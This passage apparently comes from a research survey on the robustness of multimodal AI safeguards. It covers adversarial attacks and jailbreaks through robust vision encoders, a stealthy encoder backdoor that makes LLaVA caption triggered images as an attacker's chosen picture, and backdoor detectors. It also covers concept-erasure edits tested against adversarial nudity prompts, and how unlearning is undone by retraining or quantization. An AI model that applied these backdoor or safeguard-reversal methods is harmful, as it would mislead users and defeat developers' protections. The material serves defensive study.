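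Adding a robust encoder beside a weak one doesn't help much. *Robust-LLaVA* reports a caption score of 93.2 at 4/255 for its robust encoder alone, under the weaker attack. When LLaVA used that encoder together with plain CLIP, the score fell to 18.1, because the attacker could attack the model through CLIP. A system with several encoders may therefore be about as vulnerable as its weakest one.

### What robustness costs and where it runs out

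Fine-tuning CLIP for robustness makes LLaVA noticeably worse at some ordinary tasks. In Malik and colleagues' 2026 comparison, accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, fell from 42.9% with plain CLIP to 31.0% with FARE-4 and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP-4. Sim-CLIP-4 therefore lowers accuracy by 18 points on clean pictures, while raising it by 7 points under the weaker attack at 4/255. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 72% of the pictures. It might still be worthwhile if wrong answers under attack do much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

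The performance loss seems to come mostly from the short fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from robustness. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA scored 46.1% on TextVQA with plain CLIP and 45.1% with ΔCLIP, but 27.1% with FARE-4. They suspect that fine-tuned encoders overfit to ImageNet.

Robustness to attacks also doesn't imply robustness to natural variation such as fog. In a test with artificial fog in *Robust-LLaVA*, caption scores fell by 84% with FARE-4 and 82% with Sim-CLIP-4 from the lightest fog to the heaviest, but only 14% with plain CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) covers classification, image segmentation and question answering under natural variation, and robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

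Attacks that robust encoders seemed to have stopped can succeed with larger perturbations. At 16/255, a budget researchers often use against commercial models, Wang and colleagues forced LLaVA to output their chosen sentences in 65% of attempts with FARE-4 and 27% with TeCoA-4. With ΔCLIP and adversarial training at 8/255, the rate was 3%. Each rate comes from only 60 attempts.

Jailbreak tests give a more mixed picture. Schlarmann and colleagues paired adversarial images with 40 harmful requests and counted how many LLaVA answered harmfully:

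| Perturbation budget | Plain CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

For perturbations up to 32/255, the robust encoders block almost all of the attack's added effect. But they don't prevent LLaVA's harmful answers to the 13 or so requests where it fails without an attack, because those answers come from the language model or from how it handles images in general. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

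A robust encoder should help even less against attacks such as HADES, which puts plainly visible harmful text and pictures in the image. In *Robust-LLaVA*'s tests, HADES succeeded 62% of the time with plain CLIP, 56% with FARE-4 or Sim-CLIP-4, and 45% to 48% with the larger robust encoders. Some of this reduction may occur because all four robust encoders make LLaVA worse at reading text in pictures.

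Nearly all of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which were built around CLIP and left it frozen. An encoder that preserves only CLIP's final vector might not fit newer systems such as Qwen3-VL, which use a further-trained encoder and features from several of its layers. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the whole vision-language model has finished training, which would at least start from the system's own trained encoder. None of these experiments shows how well that would work in a current commercial product.

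### Whether encoder scores rank defences correctly

Testing the encoder alone would save a lot of work if it ranked defences in the same order as attacks on the whole system. Schlarmann and colleagues' average scores at 4/255, shown in the table, allow a check. The encoder scores are classification accuracies on 13 datasets that the researchers had not used for fine-tuning, and the system scores combine captioning and question answering.

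| Defence | Encoder alone | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-4 | 32.4 | 26.3 | 14.3 |
| TeCoA-4 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| TeCoA-2 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| FARE-2 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

The encoder test ranks the defences correctly for OpenFlamingo but swaps the last two for LLaVA. TeCoA-2 scores 6.5 points higher than FARE-2 on the encoder but about one point lower in LLaVA. Across both systems and both budgets (2/255 and 4/255), the encoder test identifies the better of two defences in 19 of 24 comparisons, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. Several of the gaps are under one point, so some of the disagreements may be noise.

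The choice of encoder test strongly affects how well results transfer. Ranking the same four defences by their accuracy on perturbed ImageNet pictures would match LLaVA's results at 4/255 in only three of the six pairwise comparisons, which is no better than guessing. TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels, so that test favours it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, with TeCoA-4 scoring higher than FARE-4 on ImageNet (42.5% to 35.4%) but lower on LLaVA's COCO captions (41.1 to 52.8).

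No single test of the full system settles the ranking either. In the same experiments, TeCoA-4 was slightly ahead of FARE-4 on both question-answering datasets and far ahead against targeted attacks at 16/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA sometimes resists an attacker's sentence because it relies less on the picture. That would also make it less useful, and its captions were the worst of any robust version under targeted attack at 4/255.

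Encoder tests seem better at detecting large differences than small ones. Before building full systems, Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's and tested how well the mapped vectors classified perturbed images. Encoders with web-scale adversarial training did well, and those trained only on ImageNet did badly. In LLaVA, two of the web-scale encoders then scored 43.9 and 45.3 on COCO captions under the stronger attack at 8/255, while an ImageNet-only encoder scored 11.3. The ImageNet-only encoder was also much smaller, so this was an easy case. An encoder test can probably rule out poor candidates, but choosing between two good ones requires attacking the full system.

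### Backdoors that survive in larger models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested whether a backdoor in a vision encoder would also affect vision-language models that use it. Their trigger is a faint pattern that works on any picture and changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. It makes the encoder produce vectors close to those of a picture the attacker chose. In one example, LLaVA described a photo of a bus as a painting of the Mona Lisa.

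With the trigger present, LLaVA's captions named the main subject of the attacker's picture 100% of the time on all five datasets. For MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, the rate was 98% to 99%. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA can use the same encoder as the smaller one, so the backdoor also worked every time in that version, with no extra work by the attacker.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points on average when the images were clean. With the trigger, the average relative error was 77.6%. LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly on two of the benchmarks, but much of this was luck. It got 54% of the yes-or-no questions right, when random guessing would get about 50%, and 15% of the open-ended ones.

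This attack affects the generated text far more reliably than the adversarial photos in earlier sections, and Liu and Zhang's measurements suggest why. For comparison, they computed a single adversarial pattern for a clean CLIP encoder at the same budget. The table shows how closely the resulting vectors matched the attacker's picture and how often LLaVA's caption then named its subject.

| Attack and dataset | Similarity to attacker's picture | Success in LLaVA |
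|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern, Flickr | 0.515 | 10% |
| Adversarial pattern, GQA | 0.538 | 15% |
| Adversarial pattern, COCO | 0.548 | 21% |
| Adversarial pattern, VQAv2 | 0.560 | 26% |
| Adversarial pattern, VizWiz | 0.632 | 53% |
| Backdoor, all five datasets | 0.846 to 0.858 | 100% |

The attack changes the caption more often when the match at the encoder is closer. The language model seems to process a near-perfect imitation of an ordinary picture's vectors as it would the picture's own. But similarity alone isn't enough. An older backdoor method reached a similarity of 0.59 on the same encoder but succeeded at most 4% of the time, apparently because it had damaged the encoder's normal functioning.

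LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both keep their encoders frozen, which gives a backdoor the best chance of surviving. These results don't show how much of the backdoor would remain if the encoder were trained further, as is now common.

### Detecting a backdoored encoder

One way to find a backdoor is to examine the encoder before using it. The detector DECREE gives each encoder a score and flags scores below 0.1 as suspicious. It detected the older backdoor method in both encoders that Liu and Zhang tested, but the encoders backdoored with their own method scored 0.22 and 0.50, close to the scores of clean ones.

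*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each incoming picture for a backdoor trigger. It hides more and more patches of the picture and tracks how the encoder's vector changes. A clean picture's vector tends to drift gradually. If the picture contains a trigger, the vector stays almost fixed while the trigger still works, then jumps once enough of the trigger is hidden. The method flags a picture when its vectors form more than one cluster.

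Huang and colleagues compared it with two earlier detectors. The second column below covers an older attack on a small image classifier, and the other two columns cover Liu and Zhang's attack on LLaVA.

| Detector | Triggers caught, small classifier | Triggers caught, LLaVA | Clean pictures flagged, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchProcessing | 84% | 41% | 28% |
| DeDe | 89% | 7% | 30% |
| BackdoorIDS | 96% | 97% | 24% |

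DeDe worked well on the small classifier but failed on LLaVA, where it flagged clean pictures more often than triggered ones. The attack and the type of trigger changed along with the model, so model size alone may not explain the failure. Still, anyone who had chosen DeDe based on the small test would have had almost no protection in LLaVA.

BackdoorIDS cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 3%, but its false alarms make it hard to use. It flagged nearly a quarter of clean pictures, and counting those as failures lowered LLaVA's caption score on clean pictures from 85.3 to 68.7. In the experiment, 5% of the pictures contained a trigger, and about four in five alarms were false. If one picture in a thousand contained a trigger, the system would reject clean pictures at the same rate, and more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

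## Removing concepts by editing the text encoder

A text-to-image model receives a prompt only through its text encoders. Suppose a developer edits the encoder so that "topless woman in garden" produces nearly the same vectors as "woman in floral summer dress in garden". The rest of the model then can't distinguish the two requests, so it should draw the dress for both. Researchers call this concept erasure, which means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. As with robust vision encoders, developers could reuse one edited encoder in every generator built on the original.

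*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) edits the text encoder to remove the concept of nudity, using 50 prompts that describe nudity, each paired with five safe ones. Training alternates between the encoder and a small network called the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell from the vector of a single token (a word or part of a word) whether the prompt was a nude one or a safe one, and the encoder is trained so that the discriminator classifies nude prompts as safe. A second loss keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to those of the original encoder, because otherwise training could achieve this by damaging the vectors for every prompt. The image generator does not change. Training takes about five seconds on one graphics processor.

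### A bound on what the generator can produce

Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on how often the edited model can still produce the concept. Let z be the vectors that the edited encoder outputs for a prompt. Generation starts from random noise, so the same z can produce different images. Let h(z) be the probability that the image shows the concept. The concept risk of a group of prompts is the average of h(z) over that group, written R_c for prompts that ask for the concept and R_s for safe prompts.

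The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds a threshold t, added up over all t from 0 to 1. The difference between the two risks is therefore

$$R_c - R_s = \int_0^1 \Big[\Pr_c\big(h(z) > t\big) - \Pr_s\big(h(z) > t\big)\Big]\,dt$$

For any single t, the question "is h(z) above t?" is a yes-or-no classifier of vectors. Let D be the largest gap in "yes" rates between the two groups that any classifier in a given class can achieve. If the class includes every threshold on h, the expression in brackets is never larger than D. The integral runs over an interval of length 1, so it can't be larger than D either:

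$$R_c \le R_s + D$$

The paper writes D as half of the "H-divergence", a standard measure of how well classifiers can separate two groups.

Suppose the edited encoder's vectors fall in only two places, A and B. The generator never produces nudity from A but does so 60% of the time from B. If 20% of the nude prompts and 5% of the safe ones land in B, then R_c is 0.20 × 0.6 = 12% and R_s is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. D is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the bound on R_c is 18%. If both groups landed in B equally often, D would be zero and the nude prompts would be no riskier than the safe ones.

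The function h is specific to one generator, so the generator has to stay frozen. Another generator might produce nudity from B 90% of the time, or from A as well. The same proof works for that generator, but only if D also covers its thresholds. If the two groups of vectors had exactly the same distribution, no generator could separate them, and the edit would protect every generator. A small D estimated with a simple classifier guarantees much less, because a new generator may respond to a difference that the classifier missed.

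All the information about the prompt must also pass through the edited vectors. If a second, unedited encoder still sends the generator the word "nude", a classifier can use that encoder's output to separate the groups, and D returns to nearly 1. Both risks are also averages over particular kinds of prompts. An attacker who searches for strange wording is not drawing from those prompts, and the average can be low even if one prompt works every time.

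Farashah and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoder's vectors and found that the edit made the two groups harder to separate at every layer. They use this to check that D shrinks but don't calculate a guarantee from it, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. A guarantee would probably be loose anyway. If a classifier could still sort an equal mix of nude and safe prompts with 75% accuracy, D would be at least 0.5, and the bound would allow nudity from half of the nude prompts.

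### Results in the generator the encoder came from

The table shows how often Stable Diffusion produced nudity in Farashah and colleagues' tests, averaged over three public collections of prompts designed to get past safeguards (Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D). The tests used NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, to classify the images.

| Method | Part it changes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
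|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 42.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 56.0% | not tested |
| ESD | image generator | 32.6% | not tested |
| DES | text encoder | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| TEA | text encoder | 1.1% | 7.5% |

Editing the text encoder can evidently work very well in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Safe-CLIP does worse than ESD, which doesn't change the encoder. Samuele Poppi and colleagues released Safe-CLIP in 2024. They fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders to break the links between unsafe inputs and unsafe regions of its vector space. They then put the text encoder into Stable Diffusion and the image encoder into LLaVA, and reported less unsafe output from both. A later method, SafeR-CLIP, moves each unsafe input towards the most similar safe one, so that the edit changes the rest of CLIP less.

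In LLaVA, an edit like this can only change how the model handles pictures, because written requests don't pass through CLIP.

DES and TEA are practically tied on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on version 3.5 DES leaves more than three times as much nudity as TEA. This comparison tests whether the methods transfer, because the researchers trained new encoders for the newer model. TEA trains a separate discriminator for each of version 3.5's three text encoders. Results on the older model alone would have given no reason to prefer TEA.

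A low rate can also mean that the edit has damaged the model's ability to draw what users ask for. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) pushed an early layer's vectors for nude prompts in random directions. Nudity on one set of prompts fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the average CLIP similarity between ordinary captions and the resulting images also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187.

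Farashah and colleagues found a similar problem when they erased celebrities. A face-recognition model can't identify anyone in a picture without a face, so such pictures count as successful erasures. With ESD, only 66% to 74% of the images meant to show the erased celebrities contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% with TEA. But erasing ten celebrities with TEA also lowered the recognition rate for 100 others from 89.8% to 82.6%.

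### Moving an edited encoder into Flux

Because FLUX.1 shares some text encoders with Stable Diffusion, researchers can test direct transfer by copying an edited encoder across. Lee and colleagues did this with two edits to CLIP's text encoder. Earlier studies had traced many visual attributes to the first of its blocks, the groups of layers that process the prompt one after another. Diff-QuickFix, an older method, edits a single matrix in that block, for example to make "Van Gogh" behave like "painting". Lee and colleagues' own method, HiRM, also changes only the first block but sets its goal at the last one. For a prompt of T tokens that contains the concept, it minimises

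$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - c\, r_t \rVert^2$$

where h_t is the last block's vector for token t, r_t is a random direction of length 1, and c sets the strength of the push. The reasoning is that vectors in the first block contain features that many concepts share, whereas the last block represents the meaning of the prompt as a whole.

The next table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged. The Ring-A-Bell figures are for one of the three versions tested. I2P contains 4,703 prompts from real users, none designed as attacks.

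| Generator and prompts | No edit | Diff-QuickFix | HiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ring-A-Bell | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Flux, Ring-A-Bell | 88.4% | 57.9% | 37.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, MMA | 67.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Flux, MMA | 25.4% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | 17.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Flux, I2P | 4.5% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

HiRM's encoder cuts nudity in Flux by more than half on the adversarial prompts, with no measurable loss on ordinary captions. On I2P it cuts nudity by only 28%, compared with 95% in Stable Diffusion. Diff-QuickFix has almost no effect on I2P in Flux but helps on the adversarial prompts.

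Flux gets only a summary vector from CLIP, and neither method edits T5. This violates the bound's condition that there be a single text route, and it's a little surprising that HiRM achieves as much as it does. Lee and colleagues conclude that good transfer is a strength of HiRM rather than of CLIP edits in general. Their results don't show which part of HiRM is responsible. Neither edit could transfer at all to the version of FLUX.2 that uses Qwen3 in place of CLIP.

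In a cleaner test, Farashah and colleagues loaded both the CLIP and T5 encoders they had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into Flux, so the generator had no unedited text encoder. The average rate of nudity fell from 66.2% to 24.5%, but the rate on Ring-A-Bell was still 48.1%, compared with 6.3% for the same encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The researchers then inspected the images counted in the 48.1%. They report that the people in them were clothed and that NudeNet had flagged bare skin on shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. They suggest that Flux's more realistic skin may trigger the detector more often. To check, they rated the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether images are safe.

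| Prompts | NudeNet, no edit | NudeNet, TEA | LlavaGuard, no edit | LlavaGuard, TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |

Most of the 48.1% disappears with the second judge, which supports their explanation. But LlavaGuard also flags far fewer images from the unedited model, so it may just be more lenient. Without human ratings of the same images, it's hard to know which judge is more accurate. The Ring-A-Bell sample is also small. All its percentages for Flux match whole numbers out of 79 images, so 48.1% would be 38 images and 16.5% would be 13.

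Even by the more favorable measure, about one in six of these prompts still works. Changing the generator affected the results, so the two encoders' vectors for nude prompts probably still differ from those for safe prompts. Flux may respond to that difference more strongly than Stable Diffusion 3.5 does.

### Why older methods don't carry over easily

Most of the older erasure methods edit the image generator instead of the text encoder. They usually edit cross-attention, where each part of the developing image draws information from the prompt's vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does this in separate layers, so a method can change how those layers handle "nude" without changing the rest of the generator.

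Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, point out that Flux and the video generator Open-Sora have no separate cross-attention layers. These models join the text and image vectors into one sequence and mix them all in a single attention step, so they have no exact counterpart to the matrices that the older methods edit.

T5 causes a different problem for erasure methods that use CLIP's vectors to find words similar to the unwanted concept, or to choose unrelated words to protect. In T5, the closest matches can be unrelated to the concept. Fan and colleagues searched its vocabulary of more than 30,000 words for the closest matches to "nude" and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, made a similar comparison using the average difference between 50 pairs of prompts with and without nudity. The closest words to that difference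 were "nudes", "nude" and "naked" in CLIP, but "matter", "taking" and "according" in T5.

These lists don't mean that T5 lacks the concept, since Flux readily produces nudity from prompts that T5 has encoded. T5's vector for a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence, so the vector for a word on its own is a poor guide to its vector in a prompt. T5's output can also be about 18 times as large as CLIP's, with up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, compared with 77 vectors of 768. Searching for difficult prompts during training, as some methods do, therefore takes much more computation with T5.

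Researchers can still adapt older methods to Flux by choosing new layers to train. Lee and colleagues did this for ESD and CA, which retrain parts of the generator. They also ran UCE, which calculates its edit to the attention weights directly.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell, Flux | I2P, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P, Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.4% | 17.8% | 4.5% |
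| UCE | 6.3% | 65.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| CA | 52.6% | 11.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ESD | 78.9% | 41.1% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

With both sets of prompts, UCE is the best of the three methods on Stable Diffusion and the worst on Flux. A developer who relied on the older Stable Diffusion results to choose a method for Flux would therefore have picked the worst of the three.

However, two older methods, CA and ESD, do better on Flux than on Stable Diffusion with Ring-A-Bell's prompts, perhaps partly because Ring-A-Bell relies on how CLIP represents individual words, so its prompts may be less effective against T5. But on I2P, all three methods remove a smaller share of the nudity in Flux than in Stable Diffusion.

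Results also depend on how a method is adapted and tested. On 109 I2P prompts with a high nudity score, Jiang and colleagues found that unedited Flux produced nudity 44% of the time. CA reduced this to 32%, a much smaller relative drop than in Lee and colleagues' test. Another older method, EAP, made no difference, while ConceptPrune, which removes selected neurons, reduced the rate to 10%.

EraseAnything++ is designed for the newer generators. It leaves the text encoder alone and trains a small set of added weights inside the generator. Each training step has to weigh erasing the concept against preserving everything else. Let g_e be the direction of change that most improves erasure, and g_p the direction that most improves preservation. The method moves in the direction

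$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_p \cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\right)$$

where ε here is the amount of damage to preservation that the developer will tolerate at each step. For example, if g_e = (1, −1), g_p = (0, 1) and ε = 0.2, then λ = 0.8 and d = (1, −0.2). The step keeps all of its movement in the first coordinate, which doesn't conflict with preservation, and cuts the harmful movement in the second from 1 to 0.2. In practice the method estimates λ from changes in the preservation loss, which saves computing the two directions separately.

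A method designed for Flux does not necessarily work well. An earlier version, EraseAnything, left a nudity rate of 29% in Jiang and colleagues' test, about the same as some of the adapted methods. In Lee and colleagues' test, it left a rate of 29.5% on Ring-A-Bell. When they also replaced Flux's CLIP encoder with the one edited by HiRM, the rate fell to 3.2%, and scores on ordinary captions stayed the same. In Flux, the edited encoder seems more useful alongside another safeguard than on its own.

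### Concepts that return after further training

Erased concepts can come back if someone trains the model further. Jiang and colleagues showed this for several erasure methods on Flux. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then tested six methods on both Flux and Stable Diffusion 1.4. After further training, the average rate of explicit nudity rose from 7.6% to 50.5% on Flux and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Results on the older model seem to have predicted this weakness in Flux, although they are a poor guide to which erasure method will work best on it.

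Neither study tested HiRM or TEA. Farashah and colleagues also exclude attackers who can change the model's weights. An edited text encoder offers little protection against such attackers, because anyone running the model on their own computer can restore the original public encoder without retraining anything. The edit is better suited to a hosted service whose users can only send prompts.

### What CLIP classification scores say about generation

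Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Researchers who study unlearning in CLIP often measure it with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the text label closest to a picture. In *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, one version of CLIP identified 68% of box turtles before unlearning and 1.2% afterwards. Its accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. Lin and colleagues also checked which pictures CLIP retrieved, but their main experiments generated no images.

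A developer can learn almost nothing about text-to-image generation from these scores. ICED's training objective adjusts CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder. If training leaves the text encoder unchanged, Stable Diffusion would draw box turtles with it as well as before.

Classification scores would be an imperfect guide to image generation even after an edit to the text encoder, because classification depends on which label scores highest. Suppose a photo of a box turtle has a similarity of 0.30 to "box turtle" and 0.28 to "mud turtle", and an edit lowers the "box turtle" similarity to 0.27. CLIP now mislabels the photo, although the text vector has hardly moved. An image generator doesn't choose between labels, and it would probably still draw a box turtle from the slightly altered vector.

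Classification also uses one summary vector per label, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a vector for every token in the prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied TEA's adversarial training only to the tokens that named nudity, 28.3% of MMA prompts still worked, compared with 1.2% when they applied it to all tokens. CLIP's attention layers had spread information about the concept to the vectors of other words, where the generator could still use it. A summary vector might show no trace of a concept that remains in other tokens' vectors.

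A small shift in the encoder's output may not affect the image at all. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put a request to forget a concept before prompts that asked for it, without changing any weights. Across ten concepts, the request lowered the similarity between the prompt's vector and the concept's by an average of 0.045, but the similarity between the generated images and the concept fell by only 0.0006. The two numbers aren't on quite the same scale, because one compares text with text and the other compares images with text, but the images clearly still showed the concept.

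Wu and Harandi (2024) provide the best evidence that classification and generation results can agree. In *MUNBa*, they made CLIP forget one class of pet, which lowered its accuracy on that class from 52.2% to 2.5% with almost no loss on ImageNet. They then put an edited CLIP text encoder into Stable Diffusion, and a classifier assigned none of the generated images to the forgotten class.

The two results may not come from the same edited model. The classification scores are for CLIP ViT-B/32, whose text vectors have 512 numbers, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs vectors with 768. Wu and Harandi presumably edited a second CLIP for the generation test, and its classification score could have been different. Forgetting was also less complete when they removed three classes at once. Accuracy on those classes fell from 73.4% to 32.5%.

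An edit meant to remove one concept can also change what the generator draws for others. Given the prompt "A photo of Persian", the original Stable Diffusion drew a rug. With the edited encoder it drew a cat, probably because the training that preserved the remaining pet classes had strengthened them. The forgotten class did not return in this example.

Lee and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues tested their edits directly on generated images. That is the right test for an image generator, but it leaves open how well a test on CLIP, which takes less compute, could have predicted the result. To find out, researchers would need to score a range of edited text encoders by classification and then generate images with each one.

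## Unlearning results in language models under new tests and models

Image generators can regain an erased concept after further training, and language models have a similar problem. A developer may want a language model to forget private records, a copyrighted book or details about a pathogen. Retraining the model without that text would cost too much, so researchers look for ways to change the finished model. They mostly test these methods on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a method that succeeds in one test often fails in another.

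### What a typical study does

Many studies use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget some of the authors (the forget set) without losing the others (the retain set). Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the model less likely to give the original answer. Nothing in the method tells it when to stop, and it soon ruins the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the answer becomes less likely. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, give its loss for a question x and answer y as

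$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta r), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the current model's probability for the answer, π_θ₀ is the original model's, and σ is the logistic function. NPO's push against the answer is 2σ(βr) times as strong as gradient ascent's. At the start, r is 0 and the two are equally strong. If β is 0.1, NPO's push falls to 24% of gradient ascent's by the time r reaches −20. For a 50-token answer, an r of −20 means each token is on average about a third less likely than it was under the original model.

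SimNPO, a later version of NPO, removes the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the answer's length. RMU instead redirects the activations that the forget set produces inside the model. Most methods also penalize changes on the retain set.

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared several methods on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and Harry Potter books. The table shows results for news articles with Llama-2 7B. Scores from 0 to 100 measure word overlap with the true text or answer.

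| Model | Forgotten articles, word for word | Facts from forgotten articles | Facts to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| RMU | 27.2 | 47.8 | 42.0 |

The standard to match is the retrained model, which doesn't score zero on forgotten material because a model can guess some words and facts. Gradient ascent forgets perfectly only because it destroys the model. NPO and SimNPO reproduce less of the articles' wording than the retrained model but answer many more questions about the facts.

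Such experiments stand in for the harder task of removing something that a large deployed model learned during pretraining. The models in the experiments are small and learned the material in a recent round of fine-tuning. The forget set is also exactly defined, whereas facts about a virus or a famous person may appear in thousands of documents that nobody has listed. A product may also be able to look up information that was removed from its model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of a model alone can't establish removal from a system with retrieval, memory or tools.

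Two other benchmarks, WMDP and RWKU, avoid fine-tuning by targeting knowledge that ordinary models already have. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and RWKU covers famous people. Neither includes a retrained model for comparison. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that a low score on these benchmarks shows suppressed knowledge or ability, and that "unlearning" should mean matching a model retrained without a specified set of data.

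### Forgotten answers that return

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on Zephyr-7B. RMU had cut the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised accuracy back to 62.4%.

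Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that further training restores the most forgotten material when the training text is on a related topic. But BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) allowed the same number of steps for each dataset and recorded the best result during training. Related text then lost most of its advantage. After Llama-2-7B unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler restored its answers about as well as passages about Harry.

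Yoon, Hong and colleagues suspected that the form of the text matters more than its topic. They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits, d, needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

For example, "cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75.

The researchers then made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still name them when given details such as a birthplace and birth date. They retrained it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions that asked for the names of different authors. The questions about different authors were closer in form to the test questions (0.45, compared with 0.23) and consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on these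 questions brought names back within a few updates, while retraining on the other facts restored none. The pattern also held for NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest but lost all its effect after retraining.

The new questions did not contain the answers. A model that had never been trained on the ten authors named none of them at any point during 47 steps of the same training.

Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the repeated phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") rather than the names. Training on similar questions restores the phrasing, which brings back the names. To fix this, they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, further training no longer brought the names back.

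But unlearning also badly damaged the models. Their answers about authors they were supposed to remember scored only 0.10 for word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.41 with the reworded forget set. Further training may therefore have restored a general ability to answer such questions, along with the forgotten names. TOFU's questions are also unusually uniform, so similarity of form might matter less for knowledge that a model learned from varied documents.

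Forgotten text can also return without any training. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.3 and 0.4, an original weight of 0.32 and an unlearned weight of 0.34 both become 0.3, and the edit disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits. Rounding probably explains much of this result.

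Di Gennaro and colleagues repeated the test on MUSE and included a retrained model. The table shows their results for the Harry Potter books with a 7-billion-parameter model. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. MASC, their own method, stops when the model no longer scores the forgotten words much higher than likely alternatives.

| Model | Wording, full precision | Wording, 4-bit | Facts, full precision | Facts, 4-bit |
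|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 14.5 | 14.0 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
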